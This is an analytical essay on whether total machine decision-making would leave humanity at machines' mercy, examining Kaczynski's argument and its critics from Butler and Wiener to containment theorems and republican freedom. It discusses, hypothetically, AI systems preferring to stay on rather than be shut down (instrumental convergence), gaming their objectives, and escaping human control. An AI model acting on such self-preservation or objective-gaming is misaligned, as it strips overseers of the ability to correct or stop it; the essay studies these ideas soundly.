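# Whether total machine decision-making would leave human fate dependent on machines

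## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Total machine decision-making is a state in which machines make every consequential decision and no person reviews those decisions or can overrule them. A short argument about this state has circulated since 1995. The argument is that nobody could predict what the machines would do, so humanity's fate would depend on them. People could also reach this state without choosing it, by handing over one decision at a time, each for a good reason, until they could no longer take the decisions back. The common reply is that machines stay under human control, because people build them, set their aims, check their work and can stop them.

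Theodore Kaczynski set out the argument in paragraphs 172 to 174 of *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995). It reached technical readers second-hand. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took it from Kurzweil for his Wired magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). The wording changed slightly ("all power" became "all the power") without affecting the meaning.

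Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley, murdered three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995 (Ole Martin Moen, *The Unabomber's Ethics*, 2019). The Washington Post published his manuscript, written under the name FC, as a separate supplement on 19 September 1995. In a preface, the newspaper explained that he had threatened to send another bomb, with intent to kill, unless it or The New York Times printed the text, and that the Attorney General and the director of the FBI had recommended publication. Members of his family recognised his style of argument and went to the police.

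One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. He added that calling Kaczynski a Luddite "does not dismiss his argument". He saw some merit in the reasoning of this single passage and felt compelled to confront it. Moen considers whether anyone should discuss such a text at all, since attention may make violence look like an effective way to spread ideas. He decides that they should, because the ideas are already widely known and it would be worse if nobody examined them carefully.

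Whether an argument is sound depends on its premises and steps, not on who wrote it. Moen rejects Kaczynski's theory as a whole, largely because Kaczynski counts the harms of technology and gives its benefits little or no weight. That objection does not apply to paragraphs 172 to 174, where Kaczynski grants that machines would make better decisions than people do and describes a problem that arises from this.

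### The passage in steps

Put in order, with the connecting remarks left out, Kaczynski reasons as follows.

1. Computer scientists succeed in building machines that can do everything better than people can.
2. Large, organised systems of machines then presumably do all the work, and nobody needs human effort any more.
3. Either people let the machines make all their own decisions without human oversight, or people keep control over the machines.
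4. If the machines make all the decisions, nobody can guess the results, because nobody can guess how such machines would behave.
5. The fate of humanity is then at the mercy of the machines.
6. People would reach this position by drift. They would neither hand over power on purpose nor lose it to a machine revolt. As society grows more complex and machines more intelligent, people let machines make more and more decisions, simply because the results are better.
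7. At some stage the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently. The machines are then in effective control.
8. People cannot simply switch the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".
9. If people do keep control, ordinary people may control their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite controls the large systems.

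Step 1 is a supposition, so a reader who doubts it has reason to call the argument irrelevant rather than false. But the steps about drift require only that machines are better than people at making the decisions that keep a society running, and that people lose the ability to make those decisions themselves. Machines might meet that requirement even if they were worse than people at other tasks, such as writing poetry.

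In step 3, Kaczynski presents two options but gives no reason to think they are the only ones. Machines might make most decisions while people reviewed a sample or kept a veto over a few kinds of decision. Much of the dispute is about whether such a middle position can last.

Steps 4 and 6 are also in tension. People hand over decisions because the machines' results are better, so they have a record of results to go by, yet in step 6 the results are impossible to guess. The two steps are consistent only if the record stops being a guide at some point. While people still make some of the decisions, they can compare the machine's with their own, but after step 7 they have nothing to compare. Anyone who defends the argument has to spell this out, because Kaczynski does not.

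Kaczynski does not predict what machines would do if they were in full charge. Moen summarises him as expecting intelligent machines to lead either to the eradication of humans or to a life like that of domesticated animals, but both outcomes belong to step 9, where the people in the elite bring them about.

### A bank that stops deciding

A bank's loan decisions can illustrate how the terms differ. At first, a loan officer reads each application and decides whether to approve it, using a machine's score as advice. After a while, some officers follow the score without opening the file. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The bank then finds that the score predicts defaults better than its officers do, so it delegates the decisions to the machine, which means it lets the machine decide but keeps the right to take the job back. The bank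 also has human oversight as long as somebody watches the machine's decisions, checks them and can correct them.

Ten years later the bank handles twenty times as many applications. The officers have retired and nobody has replaced them. The old scoring program has given way to an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by choosing and taking actions itself. This one collects the documents, sets the interest rate and pays out the money. The bank now relies on the machine, meaning that it needs the service and losing it would harm the bank. Reliance by itself is not alarming, since the bank also relies on electricity.

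Nobody at the bank can judge loan applications any more, or tell whether the machine judges them well. The directors still have the right to take lending back, but they no longer have the means to do it. Human control means having an option that secures the outcome people want, whatever the machines do, and the directors have no such option. The bank will prosper or fail depending on how well the machine lends, and the directors could not prevent either outcome. The board never voted for this, but control was lost gradually through many delegations that each made sense at the time, a process called drift.

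The bank can hire loan officers from a rival, or a regulator can close it and move its customers elsewhere, but humanity has no rival to hire from. For the argument to apply to humanity, what happens at the bank would have to happen in most important institutions, until people lost effective influence over outcomes they care about. Recent writers call this process gradual disempowerment.

### Four claims that can fail separately

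Kaczynski runs four claims together in one paragraph, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

Step 4 claims that the machines' behavior would be unpredictable, a worry related to one the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised in 1960. Kaczynski's only support is that it is impossible to guess how such machines might behave, which nearly restates the claim. The claim also needs narrowing, because people who cannot predict a machine's individual decisions may still be able to predict the outcome. Someone playing chess against a strong program cannot foresee its next move but can foresee quite well that it will win.

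Whether people are at the machines' mercy depends on their power to intervene. Even thoroughly unpredictable machines would not have people at their mercy if people could always stop them in time. But people who could predict the machines' every action would still be at their mercy if they could do nothing about it, so better forecasting would not refute step 5.

Drift is a forecast about what managers, officials and customers do when a machine offers a better result. Machines already make some decisions, so there is evidence on whether the forecast is right. Even if it is wrong, total machine decision-making could still come about in another way, such as a deliberate handover.

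The remaining point is that the off switch is useless. In Kaczynski's account the switch works, but people are deterred from using it by what would happen to them afterwards. People who say that someone can always pull the plug usually mean only that the machines can be turned off. To answer step 8, one would have to show that people could survive the shutdown, or that they could shut the machines down piece by piece while something else took over the work.

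The other steps depend heavily on this one. If people could switch the machines off and bear the consequences, drift would lead only to a very large amount of reversible delegation, and nobody would be at the machines' mercy.

### Forerunners

Most of this argument was old by 1995. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler wrote that machines were gaining ground "day by day" and that more and more people were spending their lives tending them. He later developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon*. The letter is playful, as when it calls courtship between steam engines a remote prospect, but its reasoning is orderly. Butler expected the machines to rule kindly, as people on the whole treat their horses and cattle kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. He thought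 this reassurance would hold only until machines could reproduce without help.

At the end of the letter, Butler called for every machine to be destroyed. He then considered the objection that this was no longer possible, and answered that if so, our servitude to machines had already begun. Kaczynski made the same point about being unable to turn the machines off 132 years later.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, was more confident that people could switch machines off. Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a 1951 warning in which Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he thought, the species ought to feel greatly humbled. Turing was imagining machines cleverer than people but not, in that remark, people who could no longer do without them, so turning off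 the power was still an option.

The statistician I. J. Good came closer to the later argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he predicted that machines would make useful political and economic suggestions. He wrote that the suggestions would be needed to make up for problems the machines' own existence had created, namely overpopulation once disease was gone and unemployment once efficient robots did the work. This gives a cause for the growing complexity Kaczynski described, since each round of machines creates problems that the next is needed to solve. Good half-joked that the suggestions would be effective if they were sensible and came in sufficiently impressive boxes. He added in a note that people would tend to credit a machine with judgement once its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. His safeguard was political, a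 single machine under United Nations control. He guessed that all this would arrive in 1978.

A few years later, in a paper that other writers usually date to 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

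The condition is strange because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would have to be able to trust it before they could control it. Good's "docility" is close to what researchers now call alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue. His machine would also remove the comfort Butler took in machines' need for people, because machines that design their own successors need people much less.

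### What Kurzweil and Joy concluded

Kurzweil printed the passage in a hopeful book. He foresaw people merging with their machines and living almost forever, and Joy reports that he gave humanity a better than even chance of coming through. He also thought nobody could stop computer technology. In March 1999 The Christian Science Monitor's *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence* quoted his reasons: stopping it would mean repealing economic competition and the quest for knowledge, and the road ahead was "paved with gold", full of benefits people would never resist.

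This is a weaker reply to paragraph 173 than it sounds, because Kaczynski also thought that people would never refuse the benefits (his step 6). He and Kurzweil agree about why people would come to rely on machines but disagree about the outcome. Kurzweil's real answer may be that people will merge with machines, since someone who has become part of the machines is hardly at the mercy of a separate power. Joy thought it far more likely that the product of such a merger would not be human in any sense we understand.

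Joy had met Kurzweil by chance in a hotel bar at a conference in the autumn of 1998, where Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of the book. Readers learn that Kaczynski wrote the passage only when they turn the page, and Joy began showing friends the quotation and watching their reactions when they found out. He also looked for other opinions. The roboticist Hans Moravec had written that in a completely free market robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live, although taxes and other government measures might support them for a long while. Joy took this as support for Kaczynski, but Moravec describes a different mechanism, in which people are outbid and need not have handed over any decisions. Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, told Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to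 them. Hillis was talking about merging with robots and meant to be reassuring, but his remark would describe a gradual drift into dependence just as well.

Joy drew a lesson from the passage about unintended consequences in complex systems, then turned to a danger of his own. The products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can copy themselves, so one robot or engineered organism can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Small groups could cause such a disaster with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. In *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, published when the essay came out, The Register complained that sensationalists had pounced on the Kaczynski extract when Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication. The complaint is fair, though Joy did keep one part of the drift argument when he remarked that a series of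 small, individually sensible advances adds up to great power and great danger.

Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He came to this after rejecting the alternatives. Leaving Earth would abandon most of humanity and might only take the same dangers along. Defensive shields against the new technologies would come too late or be as dangerous as the technologies themselves. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. The reasoning was that others could easily copy the weapons and that the country would be safer without them. Treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. Joy admitted that verification would be hard, because inspectors would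 have to examine commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale. He wanted new intellectual property protections to make that openness acceptable, and a code of conduct for scientists modeled on the Hippocratic oath.

The Register doubted that such inspections were practical and that a robotic world was possible within a lifetime. It also wondered whether someone might one day prove that a machine's intelligence cannot exceed its inventor's. That conjecture was already weak, because Good had pointed out in 1962 that programs had produced some mathematical proofs better than those their programmers would have thought of. The doubt about inspections is harder to dismiss, since Joy conceded that the new technologies do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses.

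His precedent has another weakness as an answer to Kaczynski. A government can give up a weapon it hopes never to use and be safer immediately. But the 1995 passage describes people handing decisions to machines, not building weapons. Each delegation makes something work better right away, and an institution that declined would make worse decisions. Relinquishment would stop drift only if people gave up the capable machines themselves, and Kurzweil and Kaczynski both expected people to find the benefits of those machines irresistible.

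## Could anyone foresee what machines in full charge would do?

Kaczynski gave almost no support for step 4, the claim that nobody can guess how machines in full charge would behave. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), had already made a better case for it in the journal Science on 6 May 1960. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program that Wiener used as his main example, replied there four months later. They disagreed about whether a machine can do anything that its makers did not put into it.

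### Wiener's machines and Samuel's reply

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines work so much faster than people that a machine might finish its task long before anyone understood how it was doing it. He granted that people may always be able to understand a machine's workings eventually, but this could come too late for them to intervene, just as a driver may hit a wall before he can react to what he sees. He therefore rejected the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine unless people have put it in, so people can interfere with it whenever they like.

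The simplest game-playing program gives a fixed numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. It periodically stops playing to calculate which weights fit the games it won better than the games it lost, then continues with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat Samuel, who had written it. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. That is too strong for checkers, because Samuel could stop the program at any moment and it played to win, as he wanted, though he could no longer say in advance how it would play.

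Wiener also expected armed forces to use learning machines to decide when to fire nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Programmers would have to use a war game with rules for what counts as a victory. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including national survival. Four years later, in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he added that nobody is an expert in nuclear war, since an expert is someone with experience.

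Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the factory on any day of those six months, but he did not know he needed to. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but he cannot stand up because he cannot feel his body's position.

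The war machine and the bottle factory can cause a disaster even if they are predictable. Anyone could have foreseen that the factory would make a great many bottles. The harm comes when an instruction leaves out something the owner cares about and he finds out too late. Wiener advised being quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the purpose people really want.

Samuel thought all this was confused. In the part of his reply reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he held, a machine's output comes only from what people put in. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a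 threat to man".

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a Fortune magazine article, reported the reasoning behind this confidence. Samuel said that the program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He expected later programs to rewrite their own rules and even design more powerful machines. But he argued that people would stay in charge, because they would have to show the machines how, and showing a machine how to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine itself will have.

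Much of this can be true without answering Wiener. The bottle factory bankrupts its owner even though it has no will. And nothing new comes out of a machine only in a weak sense. Every theorem of geometry follows from the axioms, yet mathematicians needed centuries to find them. Alan Turing similarly remarked in 1950 that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect.

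### Systems that people train

Samuel allowed one apparent exception, which was that people might one day build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. He knew that researchers were already building devices whose connections grew stronger after successful responses, such as Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which learned to recognise letters and numbers. But he thought that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

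Developers make today's AI systems by adjusting the strength of connections, though the systems are not copies of the brain. A language model starts as billions of numbers with random values. A training program gives it a piece of text, measures how badly it predicts the next word, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes a rule for summarising a contract or translating a poem. Usually, people then compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. As *Against Coercion* (2026) points out, this further training shifts probabilities without putting hard boundaries into the code.

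Samuel's own program was a small step in this direction, since he chose the features and the program worked out their weights. In a modern system, training produces the features as well. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) describes this as a shift from handcrafted rules to learned objectives and connects it with specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program rewarded for its score in a video game. The designers want it to finish the game, but it may find a trick that earns far more points than finishing.

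Samuel was right that a trained system's behavior comes from the data, the objective and the ratings that developers supplied. But he was wrong about intentions. A designer who wanted a system to finish a game and got one that collected points endlessly did not intend the collecting, and specified no rule that led to it. A system might also acquire an objective that matches its designers' throughout training and departs from it afterwards. Melo and colleagues consider this unlikely in small models but theoretically possible in large ones.

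Samuel's reassurance also depended on how people programmed in the 1960s. They had to understand a task thoroughly before they could program a machine to do it, so their understanding had to keep ahead of the machine's abilities. Training removed that requirement, and developers now produce abilities they cannot explain. Samuel (1981) looked back in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* and judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". That was a fair judgement of the computers of 1981, because people still wrote nearly all of their programs line by line.

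### What no checking program can do

If developers cannot predict how a system will behave from what they intended, they might still be able to determine whether it will do harm by examining the finished system. Some people take a well-known computer science result on this question as proof that Kaczynski was right.

The argument begins with the halting problem, which is to find one method that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually finish (halt) or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. If one did, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The program would run forever if the method predicted that it would halt, and would halt if the method predicted that it would run forever. The method would be wrong about this program either way, so it could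 not be correct for every program.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in the early 1950s. Rice's theorem states that no method can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The theorem applies to safety because safety depends on what a program does. It does not apply to properties of the program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check.

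*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies these ideas to an AI system far more intelligent than any person. Its proof has five steps.

1. Suppose that a checker called Harm can decide, for any program and any input, whether running the program on that input will harm people.
2. Pick any program T and input I. Build a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation so that it can hurt nobody, and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
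3. The new program harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise it does not.
4. Harm's verdict on the new program would therefore settle whether T halts on I, and the same trick would work for every T and I.
5. Turing proved that nothing can settle this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then define containment as a strategy that stops a machine from acting when its actions would harm people and lets it act otherwise. This would require Harm, a procedure that decides whether the actions would harm people. They also assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and takes the state of the whole world as input. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain every such machine. The public read about this in the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, and in the newspaper stories that followed.

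The title of the press release goes well beyond the proof. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explains why. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people who build an AI system need to know only about that system. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every statement in mathematics, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Designers could also build a superintelligent machine that does not run arbitrary programs, and could write its code in a form that is easier to check.

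Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers as an example, but it later supported their critics. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible before halting, and no general method can identify one. When the researchers wrote, about 40 machines with five internal states were still in doubt because nobody had proved that they run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

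Their definition of containment is also very demanding, because it forbids both letting a harmful program run and blocking a harmless one. A checker that blocks every program it cannot prove safe will never let a dangerous one through, provided its definition of safety is right. It will also block many harmless programs. Engineers accept that limitation for some critical software, such as the programs that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such methods work only for very restricted programs, and that people want superintelligent machines for problems like epidemics and poverty, which do not fit the restrictions. They may be right, but then the dispute is over how much usefulness people would give up for safety, and a theorem cannot settle that.

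Melo and colleagues describe how a system might be made checkable. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always halts. In principle, someone could test every possible input, but inputs of only 300 bits would require 2^300 tests, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Their practical alternative is a second program, called a judge, that inspects each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This check is no longer guaranteed to work when developers run the network in a loop to make an AI agent, because the loop may never produce a final output to inspect. Forcing the agent to stop after a set number of steps restores the guarantee. The approach assumes that somebody can write a judge that reflects what people want, which was the difficulty in Wiener's war game.

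A machine that redesigns itself is harder to certify than a fixed one. In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that people can verify one fixed system at one moment. He then applies Rice's theorem to a system's changes to itself, and proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. A supervising machine does not help, because one general enough for the job has the same limit. CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs applies here too, since people could refuse any change that came without a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita argues that each method of this sort gives up some generality, speed or exactness.

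The theorems do not prove that machines in full charge would be unpredictable. But every remedy in this dispute needs someone to insist on a checkable design, write the judge and refuse unproven changes. Under total machine decision-making, no person would do any of these things. Machines might do them for one another, but people would then have to trust checks they could not verify themselves.

### Foreseeing the result

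*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates Vingean uncertainty, named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play equally well by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them all, but expects to lose because the machine plays better.

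This is a real exception to Kaczynski's claim, but it depends on the player knowing the program's goal. If he played a very strong program without knowing whether its makers had trained it to win, to lose as fast as possible or to prolong the game, its strength would barely help him predict how the game would end. People might likewise know that machines in full charge were extremely capable and still be unsure what goals they were pursuing.

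Chess also has only three results, and nothing else on the board matters once the game is over. Outside chess, someone who knows a machine's aim can predict that the machine will probably achieve it, but may know very little about the side effects. The psychologist Joshua Greene described this problem in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017). An employer who tells an employee to solve a problem does not add that the employee must not murder anyone or spend all the company's money on it, but relies on all of these loose, unspoken assumptions. Greene asked how people could delegate anything to a flexible machine without delegating everything.

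### Means that suit many ends

Some researchers think they can predict part of what capable machines would do without knowing the machines' goals. Their claim, called instrumental convergence, is that very different goals call for the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A machine whose goal is to make bottles will make more if it has more glass and money, and none if somebody switches it off. A machine whose goal is to cure malaria or prove theorems also needs resources and has to stay on, so it has a reason to keep running even if it does not fear death.

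A simple calculation gives the idea some mathematical support. Suppose a machine has ten possible final outcomes. It gets one of them if it lets people switch it off, and it can choose among the other nine if it stays on. Someone who knows nothing about its goal might assume that it is equally likely to rank any of the ten highest. The probability that staying on is the better choice is then 9/10, or (n − 1)/n for n outcomes, which approaches 1 as n grows. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) proves a much more general version for machines that choose perfectly.

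The weak point is the assumption that each outcome is equally likely to rank highest. Developers train systems toward particular behavior rather than choosing their goals at random, so the resulting goals may fall mostly within the one in ten. A machine with a limited goal, such as making a thousand bottles and then stopping, also has much less reason to gather resources.

J. Dmitri Gallow tested the claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that even an agent with randomly chosen desires tends to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and prefer choices that keep more choices open later. He did not find the same tendency for the other means on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources, and he concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*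 (2019) that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that machines have no such history. This is a good reply to the idea that intelligence brings ambition with it, but it does not address the bottle machine, which has a reason to stay on even though it has no instincts.

If machines in full charge pursued lasting goals, they would probably tend to keep their options open and avoid losing their position. That would matter a great deal to people who wanted their decisions back. But this modest prediction leaves open whether the machines would use their position to run good hospitals or to fill the world with bottles.

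### Many machines at once

Kaczynski wrote about large systems of machines. A person who understood every machine in such a system might still be unable to predict what the machines would do together. The standard example is the flash crash on the American stock market on 6 May 2010.

The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate American markets, reconstructed the crash in a joint staff report that September. Investors were nervous and prices were already falling when, at 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began trading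 them rapidly back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

The Dow Jones index lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them within about twenty more. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds.

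As far as the regulators could tell, the selling program worked as the firm had set it to. The damage came from the way the programs reacted to one another, which nobody had planned. People still don't fully agree on the causes. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and economists still argue about how much his orders mattered. Understanding came years after the event, which is close to what Wiener expected.

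Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI control, told Conn that people are too slow to respond to events in algorithmic trading. He is right that nobody could have intervened by hand between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27. But the five-second pause worked because people had written a stopping rule beforehand. They needed to predict only that prices might one day fall too fast, not this particular crash. A rule like that protects against kinds of trouble someone has already thought of.

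### If no guess were possible

People can therefore foresee something of what machines in full charge would do, although much less than they would like. Kaczynski made the stronger claim that it would be impossible to guess the results at all. If he was right, nobody could infer either that the machines would ruin humanity or that they would look after it.

Anyone who argues that ruin would still be more likely has abandoned step 4 as Kaczynski stated it, because the argument is a conjecture about results. It is a reasonable conjecture, since people need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and most ways of rearranging the world would not provide them. Dividing the chances equally does not settle how likely ruin is, because the result depends on how the possibilities are listed. Ruin gets one half if the possibilities are ruin and survival, but one third if they are ruin, neglect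 and kindness, and somebody who truly knows nothing has no reason to prefer one list to the other.

Step 5 therefore cannot rest on step 4. It has to rest on people's inability to prevent what the machines did.

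## What would it mean for human fate to depend on machines?

A prisoner is at the mercy of a guard because the guard decides how to treat him and he has nothing to fall back on. A hospital's reliance on the power grid is different. Patients may die if the grid fails, but the grid does not decide whether to deliver electricity, and the hospital has a diesel generator.

Whether machines make the decisions and whether people have a fallback are separate questions. If machines decided every hour which buildings received power, a hospital would still be safe if its generator could carry the load. Without a generator, it would be helpless when a storm cut the power, even though no one had decided to cut it. When Kaczynski claimed that humanity's fate would be at the mercy of machines in full charge, he had in mind both that machines would decide and that people would have no fallback.

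### When an objection counts

The bank's directors had lost control because nothing they could do would guarantee a good outcome. Formally, people control an outcome X if they can take an action h that produces X whatever action m the machines take.

Suppose machines run all of a country's hospitals. They may serve the patients or neglect them, and people may accept what the machines do or object. Suppose also that objecting returns the hospitals to doctors, who are slower and make more mistakes but treat everybody adequately. There are four possible results.

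| An objection overrules the machines | Machines serve people | Machines neglect people |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | excellent care | no care |
| People object | adequate care | adequate care |

People can guarantee themselves at least adequate care by objecting, since that secures it in both columns. They depend on the machines only for excellent care, which only the machines can provide.

Now suppose that people may still object, but the machines carry on regardless.

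| An objection does not overrule the machines | Machines serve people | Machines neglect people |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | excellent care | no care |
| People object | excellent care | no care |

The two rows are now identical, so nothing people do changes the outcome. Their fate depends entirely on the machines, even if the machines serve them well for a century.

If the doctors had all retired, like the bank's loan officers, an objection would stop the machines and leave the patients without care in either column. People could then prevent a good outcome but not a bad one.

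Human oversight matters here because people who can see how the machines are behaving can accept excellent care while it lasts and object as soon as neglect begins. Without that view, they have to choose blindly between adequate care and a gamble, like Wiener's factory owner.

Under total machine decision-making, nobody can overrule a machine on any consequential question, so the table with identical rows applies by definition. Kaczynski's conclusion that humanity would be at the mercy of the machines then follows almost directly, without predicting what the machines would do. His opponents can accept this conclusion and still argue that people would never reach that state, that they could get out of it, or that it would not be bad.

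### What the designers decided

The conclusion follows only "almost" automatically because it assumes that the machines could neglect people as well as serve them. If their designers had made neglect impossible, people's fate would seem to depend on what the designers chose years earlier, which the machines would merely carry out.

This objection succeeds if the designers could settle in advance how the machines would treat people, and if no later change to the machines could undo that. Both conditions are hard to meet because trained and self-modifying systems are hard to predict.

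Even if both conditions held, people would not regain control. Suppose designers in 2040 permanently fixed a definition of good care that counted only years of life. Patients in 2090 who would rather die at home than spend another year in hospital could not change it. A constitution also binds people who never voted for it, but they can amend it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises this problem in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), arguing that locking in a machine's motives makes its idea of people's interests more likely to diverge from their own. If the objection succeeds, it shows that people would be at the mercy of the designers rather than the machines, which may be better or worse depending on the designers.

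### The kind master

Political philosophers have long debated whether people can be free under a master who always treats them well. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit argues that they cannot. He belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American Republican Party. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one.

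Pettit develops the idea from Isaiah Berlin's metaphor of a free choice as a row of doors, all of which must be open, including those the person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them at will. The person can go through any door, but only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this standby control, and he thinks it makes the choice unfree even if the doorkeeper never shuts a door.

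The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the traditional example of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is just the absence of interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, and a slave who gets better at reading his master's moods to avoid trouble becomes freer. Republicans find this absurd. They think the slave becomes freer only when something reduces the master's power over him.

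Some power over other people is harmless on this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Pettit's example of Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he does so on her terms and has to answer to her. Delegating decisions to a machine can work the same way, as long as the person who delegated them can still take back the power to decide.

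Critics of republicanism reply that what people really want is to be safe from bad treatment. William Paley suggested in 1785 that talk of domination is an obscure way of describing security from interference, and several philosophers still hold this view. They see nothing to fear from a master who is certain never to interfere. Pettit answers that republicans aim to make him less of a master, whereas their critics would be satisfied with making him a better person. Pettit's answer clarifies the disagreement but does not settle it.

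Sparrow applies Pettit's account to machines far more intelligent than people. He begins with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said in 1970 that if computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and, with luck, might become their pets. Many researchers responded by asking how to make such machines friendly. Sparrow thinks friendliness would not solve the problem, because a pet with a kind owner is still under the owner's power. Citizens can live freely under a government because it has to justify itself to them and because, as a last resort, they can overthrow it. If nobody could overthrow the machines, people would be unfree however kindly the machines treated them.

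Critics who care only about how people are treated would still need to know how reliable the good treatment was. If the machines had a 99 percent chance each year of continuing to serve people well, independently of earlier years, and nobody could correct them once they stopped, the chance of a full century of good treatment would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent a year, it would be about 90 percent. These critics therefore also have a reason to want people to be able to object effectively, as a safeguard. They might give up that safeguard if the machines were reliable enough or if keeping it had serious enough drawbacks, whereas Pettit would call people unfree even if good treatment were certain.

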